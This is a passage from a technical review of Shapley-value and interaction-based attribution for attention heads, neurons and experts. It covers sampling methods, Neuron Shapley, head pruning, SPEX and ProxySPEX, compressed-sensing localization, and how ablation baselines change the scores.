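| One of eight substitutes | 0.11 | 875 |
| One of two substitutes | 0.25 | 2,000 |

Redundant heads therefore need the most samples, because their contributions depend on which other heads are already active. A small sample can also miss their contributions entirely. If eight heads can substitute for one another, each contributes only when it comes before the other seven. After 20 random orderings, a given head has a 7% chance of never having contributed, in which case its estimated value and variance are both zero, as they would be for an idle head.

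Choosing the orderings carefully can improve the estimates without requiring more measurements. A simple method is to follow each random ordering with its reverse. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that one ordering and its reverse give the exact Shapley values if no Möbius term involves more than two players. Each ordering assigns a two-player term entirely to the player that joins later, and the reverse assigns it to the other player, so averaging the two orderings splits the term equally.

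With larger groups, one ordering and its reverse are no longer enough. In the majority vote, the ordering A, B, C gives all the credit to B, and so does its reverse. Averaging over many such pairs still converges on 1/3 each.

*Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) reports that when the players are the input variables of a regression, estimates from reversed pairs often converge more than twice as quickly. The pairs help little when the data are poorly conditioned, for example when some variables are nearly combinations of others. That is a kind of redundancy, so the speed-up may be smallest for redundant heads.

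Another option is stratified sampling, which *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) reviews. This method divides a player's contributions into groups, for instance by the player's position in the ordering, and samples from each group separately. It should suit substitutes, which contribute mostly when they join early.

A riskier way to reduce the computation is to drop the Möbius terms for larger coalitions. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores each attention head by its own term plus half of each pair term that includes it, which takes about 10,000 coalitions for 144 heads. The paper's game measures the entropy of attention patterns, not performance under ablation, so its scores do not measure the effect of removing a head. If the formula were applied to performance, it would score redundant heads badly wrong. Each of k substitutes would score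 1 − (k − 1)/2, which is correct for two substitutes but gives 0 for three and −2.5 for eight, so a researcher who pruned the lowest-scoring heads would remove all eight.

### Neuron Shapley

In 2020, Ghorbani and Zou's Neuron Shapley showed that sampling could work on a network as large as Inception-v3. One complete ordering of its filters would require over 17,000 measurements, so Ghorbani and Zou reduced the work in two ways.

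The first is truncation. They started each ordering from the intact network and removed filters one at a time. Once accuracy fell below a threshold, they stopped and assumed the remaining filters contributed nothing. For Inception-v3, they give the threshold as 20% in one appendix and 10% in another. Removing about a tenth of the filters at random disabled the network, so truncation avoided about 90% of the measurements.

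They also used a multi-armed bandit method to stop sampling filters that were already clearly inside or outside the top 100. The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower confidence limit for each filter's Shapley value, and it continues to sample a filter only while the hundredth-largest estimate lies between that filter's limits. The other filters need no further measurements, even if their exact values are still uncertain.

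On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters that classified faces by gender, plain sampling needed around 100,000 samples per filter. The bandit needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters and, on average, 8.7% as many as plain sampling. The values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988.

Ghorbani and Zou also compared Neuron Shapley with neuron conductance, which estimates a filter's importance from gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. To find the filters that matter for recognising carousels, they measured performance by accuracy on that class.

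| Filters ablated | Carousel accuracy left, by Shapley value | Carousel accuracy left, by conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 20% | 64% |
| Top 20 | 8% | 40% |

They tested each class on 25 images, so 20% and 64% correspond to 5 and 16 carousels. The advantage extended beyond one class. Reducing Inception-v3's accuracy to chance required removing 30 filters chosen by Shapley value, or twice as many chosen by conductance. This test favours Shapley values because they come from ablations and the test is itself an ablation. Ghorbani and Zou's comparison with removal effects avoids that problem. On four classes, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values together generally did more damage than removing those with the highest removal effects.

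Ghorbani and Zou report that Shapley values took 21 hours to compute on a cluster of 100 machines, and conductance took 19 hours on the same cluster. They give the total number of forward passes as 45 million, which is hard to reconcile with their description of 3,000 orderings, most of which stopped before 1,500 removals. That would be at most about 4.5 million measurements on batches of 128 images.

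When a network fails this early, substitutes are hard to detect. Suppose two filters can do the same job and the network stops working once a tenth of its filters have been removed. The job is lost before the network fails only if both filters are in that first tenth, which happens in about 1% of orderings. Each substitute therefore gets credit in about 0.5% of orderings, compared with 10% for a filter that does a job of the same size alone. If the network kept working until the last filter was removed, the ratio would be one to two instead of one to twenty.

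If the network really has lost its performance by the point of truncation, the exact Shapley values would be nearly the same, so truncation does not cause this loss of credit. In a fragile network, a component affects performance only when nearly all the others are present, so its Shapley value moves closer to its removal effect and loses much of its advantage for redundant components.

To change the redundancy directly, they also trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout on its filters. The filters in this network had Shapley values closer to zero, and removing the highest-scoring ones hurt its performance less, as one would expect if each function is spread across more filters. Removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance.

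### Shapley Head Pruning

In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) applied the same approach to XLM-R Base, a multilingual language model, to find out whether some attention heads help with one language but interfere with others. The model has 144 heads, the same number as GPT-2 small. A gate multiplied each head's output by 1 or 0, and v was the model's accuracy on 512 examples in a given language.

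They fine-tuned the model only on English examples, then computed Shapley values separately for each language. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (in 15 languages), and labelling parts of speech (in 13 languages). Because they were looking for harmful heads, their bandit stopped sampling a head once they could be confident that its value was positive. They pruned a head when the upper confidence limit on its value was negative, and did not retrain the model.

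On the sentence task, pruning four to nine heads raised accuracy in every language, by 1.59 points on average. Chinese gained the most, rising from 73.5% to 77.2%. Pruning the same number of heads at random usually lowered accuracy. One head in the sixth layer was harmful in 14 languages but helpful in Swahili, where it linked different forms of the same verb.

The part-of-speech results were less consistent. Seven languages had no confidently negative heads, so nothing changed. The other six improved, and Chinese rose from 50.2% to 62.6% after Held and Yang removed 18 heads. Removing 18 random heads also raised Chinese accuracy, to 55.3%, so about two fifths of the gain did not depend on which heads were removed.

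These results are good evidence that negative Shapley values identify harmful heads, but weaker evidence for the value of joint ablations. Held and Yang compared their scores with random pruning and a gradient-based score, but not with the effect of removing each head alone. A head that interferes with every input might also improve accuracy when ablated alone.

The method is also poorly suited to finding substitutes, because it stops removing heads in each ordering once fewer than half remain. Held and Yang chose this cut-off to emphasise how heads behave when most of the model is running. If the score averages only over removals made before the cut-off, each of two substitutes gets about 0.25 instead of 0.5, and each of eight gets less than 0.001 instead of 0.125. Unlike the truncation in Neuron Shapley, this cut-off does not depend on performance, so it discards contributions even if the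 model still works.

The bias may be an advantage for pruning. When Held and Yang removed heads in order of their scores until 44% of the model's heads were left, their scores preserved 15.1 points more accuracy than Shapley values from plain sampling. Held and Yang do not separate the effect of the cut-off from that of more efficient sampling. Their scores also preserved 12.2 points more accuracy than the gradient-based score at that size, but the gradient-based score did better once more than 80% of the heads were gone. Computing their scores took several days on one GPU and about 100 times as many operations as computing the gradients.

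### Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis

Neuroscientists used the same method before machine-learning researchers applied it to large networks. They often infer what a part of the brain does from the effects of damage to it, so they face the same difficulty as researchers who ablate one head at a time. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) concluded that understanding even simple neural systems requires lesions to several parts at once. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, in which the players are parts of a nervous system and v is performance after a set of lesions.

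Biologists can rarely make all the lesions they want. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) studied how eight pairs of sensory neurons guide a nematode worm towards chemicals. They had results for 31 of the 256 possible coalitions, so they trained a regression model to predict the rest and computed Shapley values from its predictions. The model explained 65% to 80% of the variance in held-out results. They did the same for five yeast genes, using results for 21 of the 32 combinations. They note that deleting a single gene often has little visible effect, perhaps because a duplicate or an alternative pathway takes over.

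The method remains in use in neuroscience. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies it to 150 brain areas.

Artificial networks allow a more thorough comparison because researchers can lesion them as often as they like. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) examines a small network that had evolved to play the video game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. Ablating one neuron by itself had almost no effect, but the same neuron had the highest Shapley value, estimated from 1,000 orderings. Larger samples gave consistent values.

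This shows that single ablations can miss an important neuron, though redundancy may not be the reason. Cutting only the neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single ablation, but removing the whole neuron, including that connection, did almost none. The analysis also found that another of the neuron's connections was harmful, so ablating the whole neuron may remove a helpful and a harmful influence whose effects cancel.

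Dixit and colleagues applied the method to larger models in 2025. Before turning to the experts of Mixtral 8x7B, they tested it on small networks with 200 hidden neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Some were trained with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced accuracy to chance in the regularised networks and to 50% in the others. Removing the other 160 neurons did no harm to the regularised networks. This is a stricter test than removing a few low-scoring components, because any job done only by those 160 neurons would have disappeared. It doesn't show whether some of them could replace neurons in the top 40.

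In Mixtral, one expert in an early layer was important for arithmetic, language identification and factual questions. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made no significant difference. Dixit and colleagues also extended the method to outputs with many parts. For an image generator with 1,987 filters, they calculated a separate Shapley value for each filter's effect on each pixel. Removing a group of filters that contributed to teeth made the generated faces smile with closed lips. These faces were still realistic, so a score based only on realism might not have revealed the change.

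For Mixtral, Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 orderings of the 256 experts. This took just under nine days on one A100 GPU, even with the weights compressed to 4 bits. With contributions between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee an error of no more than 0.14 for all 256 experts. The errors are probably much smaller for most experts, but small differences in rank are not very reliable.

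### Gradient shortcuts

Gradients are much faster than sampling because one backward pass through the network gives the effect of a small change in every head at once. To see how they relate to the Shapley value, suppose each head i runs with probability x_i, independently of the others. The average performance is then

f(x) = Σ over T of a(T) × (the product of x_i for all i in T)

where a(T) is the Möbius term of group T. This function is the multilinear extension of v. For the OR game, f = x_1 + x_2 − x_1x_2.

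The derivative of f with respect to x_i is head i's average contribution, given the probabilities of the others. Write e_i(q) for this derivative when every head has the same probability q. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) gives a formula from Owen (1972):

φ(i) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of e_i(q) dq

Several scores can therefore be computed from the curve e_i(q). It equals the restoration effect at q = 0, the Banzhaf value at q = 1/2 and the removal effect at q = 1, and its average over q from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value. In the OR game, e_i(q) = 1 − q, so these four scores are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, respectively.

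Estimating e_i(q) still means switching random sets of heads on and off. The shortcut is to turn the heads up gradually instead. A head with strength 0.3 outputs 30% of its normal activation plus 70% of its baseline. Let g(x) be the model's performance with the heads at strengths x. Raising all the strengths together from 0 to 1 and adding up the gradients gives

A(i) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of [∂g/∂x_i at (t, t, …, t)] dt

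This is the Aumann-Shapley value. Integrated Gradients, a popular method for scoring input features, uses the same formula. The scores add up to the total change in performance, as Shapley values do. Ghorbani and Zou approximated the integral for conductance with 50 steps. With 50 steps, scoring all the heads takes 50 forward and backward passes per prompt, regardless of the number of heads.

Suppose two heads feed a receiver that computes min(1, x_1 + x_2), where x_1 and x_2 are the heads' strengths. Either head alone is enough, so this is the OR game. In the intact model both strengths are 1 and the sum is 2, so a small change in either head has no effect and both gradients are 0. This is why methods that use only the intact model's gradients miss redundant heads. As both strengths rise together from 0 to 1, both gradients are 1 until the strengths reach 0.5, and 0 after that. Integrating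 the gradients along this path gives each head 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

The agreement partly depends on the symmetry of the example. If the receiver computes min(1, x_1 + 0.5x_2), the Shapley values are 0.75 and 0.25, but the path gives 2/3 and 1/3. They differ because the Shapley value averages over contexts where one head is fully on and the other fully off, while the path only includes states where the two have equal strength.

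A dormant backup can disappear completely. Suppose the primary head P suppresses its backup B, so that performance is

g = x_P + 0.9 × ReLU(x_B − 1.1x_P)

When each head is either on or off, this gives the same values used earlier for P and B, so the Shapley values are again 0.55 and 0.45. But when both strengths rise together, P always suppresses B, so the path gives P a score of 1 and B a score of 0.

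If the backup instead took over in proportion to P's absence, with g = x_P + 0.9(1 − x_P)x_B, the path integral would give P 0.55 and B 0.45. Every ablation has the same result in both networks, so the difference comes entirely from their behavior at partial strength. The path integral matches the Shapley value whenever g is the multilinear extension, as it is in this second network. Real transformers contain many nonlinear steps, so the two won't necessarily match.

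Taking more steps along the same path would not reveal the suppressed backup, because the path has to include states in which B is stronger than P. Turning the heads up fully, one at a time, produces such states in half of the orderings, and the integral over each step equals that head's contribution at that point in the ordering. Averaging over all orderings gives the Shapley value, but this is permutation sampling and takes just as much computation. Path integrals are therefore useful for finding heads that work together in the intact model, but risky for deciding which heads to leave out of a search for backups.

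## Fitting a sparse interaction model to random ablations

Permutation sampling produces one kind of score, and a researcher who later wants pair scores has to collect new measurements. Another approach is to ablate random subsets of heads, record the performance each time, and use regression to fit a function that predicts v(S) for any coalition S. If the function is a sum of a few terms, the researcher can calculate any index from it without running the model again.

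The difficulty is choosing which terms to include in the regression. Including every pair of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 terms, which is manageable. The 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs, 178 million triples and about 9 trillion groups of five. The methods in this section assume that few terms are large, and find those terms without listing all the candidates.

### The Fourier representation

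Möbius terms are one way of writing v as a sum. The Fourier representation is another. It gives each group T a coefficient F(T), and the coefficient counts with a plus sign if an even number of the group's heads are running and a minus sign if an odd number are:

v(S) = Σ over T of (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

F(T) = (1/2^n) × Σ over S of (−1)^|S ∩ T| × v(S)

Unlike a Möbius term, a Fourier coefficient contributes to every coalition, and only its sign changes. In the two-head games the coefficients are:

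| Game | F(∅) | F(A) | F(B) | F(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| AND | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| Sum | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |

F(∅) is the average performance over all coalitions. The pair coefficient is negative when the two components are redundant and positive when they are synergistic. Multiplying it by 4 gives the Banzhaf interaction index.

Kang and colleagues derive similar conversions for the other indices, and Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, add one for OR interactions:

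- Banzhaf value of i = −2F({i})
- Shapley value of i = −2 × Σ of F(S)/|S| over groups S that contain i and have an odd number of members
- Banzhaf interaction of T = (−2)^|T| × F(T)
- Möbius term of T = (−2)^|T| × Σ over S containing T of F(S)
- OR term of T = −(−2)^|T| × Σ over S containing T of (−1)^|S| × F(S)

(The conversion table of Butler and colleagues misprints the Banzhaf interaction as −2F(T), which is right only for single heads.)

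Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier coefficients because measurement errors stay small in them. Each coefficient is an average over all coalitions, so independent errors largely cancel, whereas a Möbius term adds them up. This protection is limited when the coefficients are converted to Möbius or OR terms, because the conversion for an eight-head group multiplies the coefficients and any errors left in them by 256.

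### What happens to a group of substitutes

Whether a behaviour looks sparse depends on the representation. The table shows the number of nonzero terms, excluding the constant, for four ways eight heads could produce a performance of 1.

| Rule | Möbius terms | OR terms | Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one head suffices | 255, each of size 1 | 1 | 255, each of size 1/256 |
| All eight are needed | 1 | 255, each of size 1 | 255, each of size 1/256 |
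| Each head adds 1/8 | 8 | 8 | 8, each of size 1/16 |
| The model works if an even number are running | 255, of size up to 128 | 255, of size up to 128 | 1, of size 1/2 |

One OR term describes eight substitutes completely, but the Fourier representation needs all 255 non-constant coefficients. These coefficients are tiny because performance is 1 in 255 of the 256 coalitions. A constant of 0.996 therefore predicts performance almost perfectly on average, but it misses the coalition that matters, in which all eight heads are off.

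This affects how we should read R², the usual measure of fit, which is the share of the variation in performance that the fitted function explains. Suppose a model has 2 units of performance, one from a single head and one that any of eight substitutes can supply. If each head runs with probability 1/2, a fit with no interactions has an R² of 98.5%. Yet it gives each substitute a weight of only 0.0078, so it misses almost all of the substitutes' contribution, which is half of the model's performance.

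Sparse fitting also makes estimates of the Shapley values less accurate. The conference abstract of *ProxySPEX* presents it as a scalable way to approximate these values. A substitute's Shapley value of 0.125 is the sum of contributions from 64 Fourier coefficients of equal size, so a sparse fit that keeps only the single-head coefficient would estimate 0.0078.

### SPEX

Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, finds large Fourier coefficients with a technique from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message after some of it has been corrupted. Their players are the words or sentences of a prompt. With heads as the players, it would work as follows:

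1. Give each head a random subset of b switches. A head runs if an odd number of its switches are on. With b = 8, the 256 settings of the switches define 256 coalitions.
2. Measure performance on all of these coalitions and take the Fourier transform of the results. This gives 256 sums, and the coefficient of every group of heads falls into exactly one of them. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
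3. Repeat the measurements with a chosen set of heads flipped, so that those that were running are ablated and vice versa. A group's coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its members were flipped. The pattern of sign changes over many such sets identifies the group.
4. Do all of this for three separate random assignments of switches. Whenever the algorithm identifies a coefficient, it subtracts it from the other sums that contain it, which may leave another large coefficient on its own. Continue until no more can be identified.

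Flipping one head at a time would reveal a group's members directly but take 144 sets for GPT-2 small. Kang and colleagues choose the sets with a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, which needs only 40. They set it up for groups of up to about five players, which leaves room to correct errors when the group is smaller.

The number of measurements is roughly 3 × 2^b × 5 log n, so it grows very slowly with the number of players:

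| Players | b = 4 | b = 6 | b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 31,488 |
| 1,024 | 2,688 | 10,752 | 43,008 |

The number of ablations SPEX needs grows much faster with the number of large coefficients than with the number of components, because 2^b must increase with the number of large coefficients. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the coefficients are not sparse, and they leave a theoretical analysis to later work. Eight substitutes violate the assumptions of both sparsity and low order, since all 255 coefficients are equal and 37 of them belong to groups of six or more.

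Including interactions clearly improves the fit on text. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA, Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with a linear fit and one that includes every pairwise interaction. The table gives R² for inputs of 32 to 63 words or sentences.

| Dataset | Linear | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| DROP | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
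| HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Most of the improvement comes from pairs, which are easy to list at this size. The case for SPEX is stronger with more players. On reviews of 128 to 255 words, it reached 0.82 with about 114 coefficients, compared with 0.63 for a linear fit. Kang and colleagues themselves suggest regressing directly on all the small groups when there are few enough.

### ProxySPEX

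SPEX still needs tens of thousands of measurements at its most accurate setting. Butler and colleagues reduced this number about tenfold, with the same R², by assuming that if a group has a large coefficient, its subsets tend to have large coefficients too. For a group of three, these subsets are its pairs and single members.

They checked this on 20 examples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one member of the group at a time and counted how often the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest. This rate consistently averaged above 80%.

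That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because single players pass almost automatically. Removing the one member leaves the empty group, whose coefficient is usually large. The majority vote scores 80% by this measure, even though its only interaction, the triple, has no pair coefficients below it. Butler and colleagues also used a more convincing measure, which checks whether each group can be built up one member at a time through other groups with large coefficients. Nearly all could. The evidence still comes from words and image patches, not heads.

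ProxySPEX exploits the pattern with gradient-boosted trees:

1. Ablate random subsets, with each player as likely to be on as off, and record performance.
2. Fit the trees. One tree asks a series of questions, such as whether head A is running and, if not, whether head B is, and predicts performance from the answers. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients, which can be done exactly. At a question about head i, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients for a group goes to that group, and half their difference goes to the same group plus i.
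4. Keep the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in the two tasks that Butler and colleagues examined.
5. Optionally, re-estimate those coefficients by regression on the original measurements.

A tree is built greedily, with each split made on the player that best separates high from low performance, so it needs some visible effect to start from. Two neurons that help only when both are on or both are off have no average effect separately, so the tree has no basis for splitting on either. Butler and colleagues' simulations confirm this weakness, as trees did badly on a function made of ten random five-player coefficients and none for fewer players. The majority vote is easier because each voter has an effect on average, and once the tree has split on A, the effects of B and C are detectable.

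A decision tree can describe eight substitutes with only eight questions ("Is A running? If not, is B?" and so on). But this tree is hard to find, because the first question improves the prediction very little and only one random coalition in 256 has all eight heads off, which gives about 20 examples in 5,000 coalitions. The three name movers and eight backups of the IOI circuit would all be off together in only two or three of the 5,000.

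Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n measurements for n players. They borrowed the formula from compressed sensing, a theory of how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements, and describe it as a heuristic rather than a guarantee. It gives about 2,100 to 8,300 measurements for 144 heads and 20,000 to 82,000 for 1,024.

### Attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. The task was the high-school US history section of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They used 120 questions to measure v and the other 111 to test the results.

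They ran separate experiments on layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32, with the 96 heads in each group as the players, while the rest of the model kept running. For each group, they ablated 5,000 random subsets of heads by setting their outputs to zero, and scaled up the remaining heads in each layer to compensate. Each measurement took about 1.7 seconds on one H100 GPU, so each group took about two and a half hours.

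The test was pruning. At three different numbers of heads to keep, Butler and colleagues used the fitted function to choose the best set, then measured the pruned model's accuracy on the held-out questions. They compared it with two alternatives:

- A LASSO fit with no interactions, which keeps the heads with the highest weights.
- Best-of-N, which tries 5,000 random sets of the required size and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the first 120 questions.

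ProxySPEX gave higher test accuracy than both in every group of layers and at every size. Butler and colleagues show the accuracies only in a chart, without stating the margins. Small margins would be weak evidence of a real difference, because with 111 questions the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about 4 points.

This result is expected if some of the heads are redundant. When random halves of the heads are ablated, a fit without interactions estimates Banzhaf values, which are low for heads with several substitutes. Pruning based on this fit may therefore remove a whole group of substitutes, while pruning based on a fit with interactions can keep one of them. However, the comparison does not show that ProxySPEX's way of finding interactions was necessary. Ninety-six heads have only 4,560 pairs, so a LASSO fit on all pairs would have been feasible and a good control.

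Butler and colleagues also divided the fitted functions' "energy", the sum of the squared coefficients, among single heads, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. Interactions made up a markedly larger share of the energy in the deeper layers, particularly interactions within a layer, even though there are about twice as many pairs across layers (3,072) as within them (1,488).

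Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude. The scaling creates interactions within layers even between independent heads, because ablating one head amplifies the outputs of the others in its layer. When half of a layer's heads are ablated, the outputs of the rest are doubled. All three groups of layers had the same scaling, so it does not obviously explain the increase with depth, but it could account for part of the within-layer share. Squaring the coefficients also removes their signs, so the energy does not show whether the heads were substitutes or complements. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so one cannot change its output to compensate for another's ablation, as a backup name mover does. They could still be redundant if later layers need the output of only one.

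### Localising heads without interactions

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the few heads that a model needs for one capability, such as arithmetic, but not for others. They left out interactions, assuming that few heads matter and that the effects of ablating them roughly add up. Compressed sensing suggests that the number of measurements should then grow in proportion to k log(N/k), where N is the number of heads and k is the number that matter. For five heads out of 1,024, this is a few dozen measurements, up to a constant factor.

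Bair and colleagues ablate only 1% to 5% of the heads at a time, measure accuracy, and fit a LASSO with one weight per head, which treats any interactions as noise. In the version they prefer, each head is ablated in about the same number of measurements. They then ablate the five heads with the most negative weights.

They compared this with two searches that ablate every head in turn. The one-shot search picks the five heads with the largest removal effects. The greedy search picks one head, keeps it ablated, and retests the others before picking the next. The table gives the accuracy loss in points for Llama-3.1-8B (for swearing, the reduction in swear words).

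| Capability | Greedy (5,120 measurements) | One-shot (1,024) | Compressed sensing (100–200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

For maths, 100 measurements worked as well as 1,024. The saving is smaller if the settings are not known in advance, because Bair and colleagues recommend starting by trying every combination of three measurement counts (100, 200 and 300) and three ablation rates. If run separately, these nine combinations take 1,800 measurements in total, more than the one-shot search.

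The greedy column is also evidence against the assumption that the effects of ablating heads are additive. If they were, the greedy and one-shot searches would choose the same five heads. The searches chose different heads, and ablating the greedy choices did more damage on all four capabilities.

The losses from ablating the two most important maths heads, L16H21 (head 21 in layer 16) and L15H13, are not additive either. Ablating both lowers performance by 35 points, while ablating only L15H13, the top-ranked head from compressed sensing, lowers it by 28. The one-shot search listed L16H21 above L15H13, so if the lists are in rank order, the separate losses should total more than 50 points. A joint loss below that total indicates synergy. This fits earlier work that Bair and colleagues cite, in which L16H21 attends to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second, since a model needs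 both numbers to add them.

The linear fit still found these heads because synergy, unlike redundancy, does not hide a head's effect when it is ablated alone. At an ablation rate of 2%, a head with one perfect substitute has an expected weight of only 2% of its job's value, and there is about a 4% chance that any of 100 measurements will ablate both heads. Bair and colleagues' method is in effect a fast way to estimate removal effects and, like them, it misses redundant heads.

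This matters for their negative results. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, no method found heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose ablation lowered performance much. The knowledge may be spread over many heads or stored mostly in the MLPs, but redundant heads would give the same result.

### When interactions can be left out

Bair and colleagues compared their method directly with ProxySPEX, using the five heads that each chose for GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B.

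| Method | Heads searched | Measurements | Loss on GSM8K (points) | Loss on arithmetic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | 41.9 | 61.2 |
| Compressed sensing | 1,024 | 300 | 41.1 | 61.2 |
| Compressed sensing | 1,024 | 100 | 34.1 | 46.1 |

The linear method did about as well as ProxySPEX with fewer measurements and over ten times as many heads to choose from. But ProxySPEX was at a disadvantage because Bair and colleagues gave it only 500 measurements, a tenth of its published budget, as they lacked the computing power for more. They also gave it an advantage by restricting it to layers 14 to 16, which contain both L15H13 and L16H21, so it had far fewer irrelevant heads to rule out. The near-tie is also less exact than it seems, since elsewhere Bair and colleagues report an average loss of 52.4 points on GSM8K for their own method at 300 measurements, 11 more than in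 this comparison.

The test also did not need interactions. It aimed to find the five heads whose removal does the most damage to a working model, and two heads with large removal effects account for most of that damage. Leaving interactions out is therefore reasonable here and saves a lot of compute. Pruning is different because it takes the model far from its intact state, where each remaining head's contribution depends on which heads have been removed. A search for backups has to account for the same dependence.

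A high R² on random ablations is not enough to justify a linear fit, as the example with eight substitutes showed. Repeating the linear fit at several ablation rates is a more informative check, because it traces the curve e_i(q) from the previous section for every head at once. An independent head has the same weight at every rate. As more heads are ablated, the weight of a head with a substitute rises, and the weight of a head that needs a partner falls. A name mover in the simplified IOI circuit has both a substitute and a partner, so its weight is highest when about half of the heads are running.

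Another option is to ablate the heads that the linear fit identifies and then repeat the fit on the damaged model, much as Wang and colleagues did to find the backup name movers. The second fit might need only a few hundred measurements. It would detect backups for a head whose removal has a visible effect, but it would miss a group of perfect substitutes, because the first fit would identify none of them to ablate.

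## What replaces an ablated component, and how the choice changes the scores

Every score described so far is computed from v(S), which depends on the baseline, meaning what the later layers receive in place of the heads that are off. Two researchers who use different baselines are therefore analysing different games, even if they use the same model, prompts and Shapley formula.

If a head outputs the same vector on every input, mean ablation and resample ablation change nothing, because both replace the vector with itself. Under those baselines the head is a dummy player with a Shapley value of zero. Zero ablation removes the vector, so the head may be indispensable under that baseline if later layers rely on it.

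### What each baseline leaves in the network

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information. A spoofed value can make the model treat the input like a different one, or it can conflict with the outputs of the other components and produce activations that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects what the component contributed, and the baselines differ in how much spoofing they add to it:

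- Zero ablation removes the whole output, including any part that never changes. Zero has no special meaning to the later layers, and a head's normal output may be far from it.
- Mean ablation keeps the constant part and deletes what varies between inputs. The average may be a value that no real input produces.
- Resample ablation inserts a value that the head does produce, but one that carries the details of another prompt, such as other people's names.
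- Optimal ablation keeps spoofing low, although even the best constant may mislead the later layers slightly.

Many experiments use a variant of resampling that takes the replacement value from a matched prompt, such as the same IOI sentence with different names. Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation. It reduces spoofing because the two prompts share most of their words, but it doesn't remove the information they have in common.

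No baseline that ignores the current input can give a lower expected loss than optimal ablation. The expected loss under resampling, for instance, is an average over the constants it might insert, so it cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant. For the median head or MLP layer on the IOI task, Li and Janson found that the loss from optimal ablation was 33% of the loss from mean ablation, 18% of the loss from resampling and 11% of the loss from zero ablation. They conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the loss measured by the other methods.

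The baseline also affected the ranking. Removal effects under counterfactual ablation had a rank correlation of 0.59 with those under zero ablation, 0.83 with those under mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 with those under optimal ablation.

Optimal ablation is harder to use in a game with many coalitions because the best constant for one head depends on which others are off. Li and Janson could not combine it with ACDC's greedy search because the search would have had to tune new constants at every step. A Shapley estimate that evaluates a million coalitions would likewise have to tune new constants for each one. One workaround is to tune a single constant per head over random coalitions, much as Li and Janson's own circuit search tunes constants while it selects edges. The game is then well defined, but the constants depend on how often each head is off.

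The constants tuned in optimal ablation carry no information about the input, so they cannot solve the task by themselves. But when a hundred heads are ablated, tuning their constants amounts to light retraining, and it may put the remaining heads in a state they never enter in the intact model. A constant could even activate a dormant backup. Removal effects of redundant heads should therefore be especially small under optimal ablation, which makes joint ablations more necessary.

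### The same two heads under four baselines

Suppose heads A and B each write one number, and a later layer adds the two. Performance is 0 when the total is 2 or less, rises by 1 for each unit above that, and stays at its maximum of 2 once the total reaches 4. On the current prompt, A writes 3 and B writes 2. Across all prompts, A writes 1 or 3 equally often and B writes −2 or 2 equally often, so their averages are 2 and 0.

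| Baseline | v(∅) | v({A}) | v({B}) | v({A, B}) | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Resample | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.875 | +0.25 |
| Optimal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

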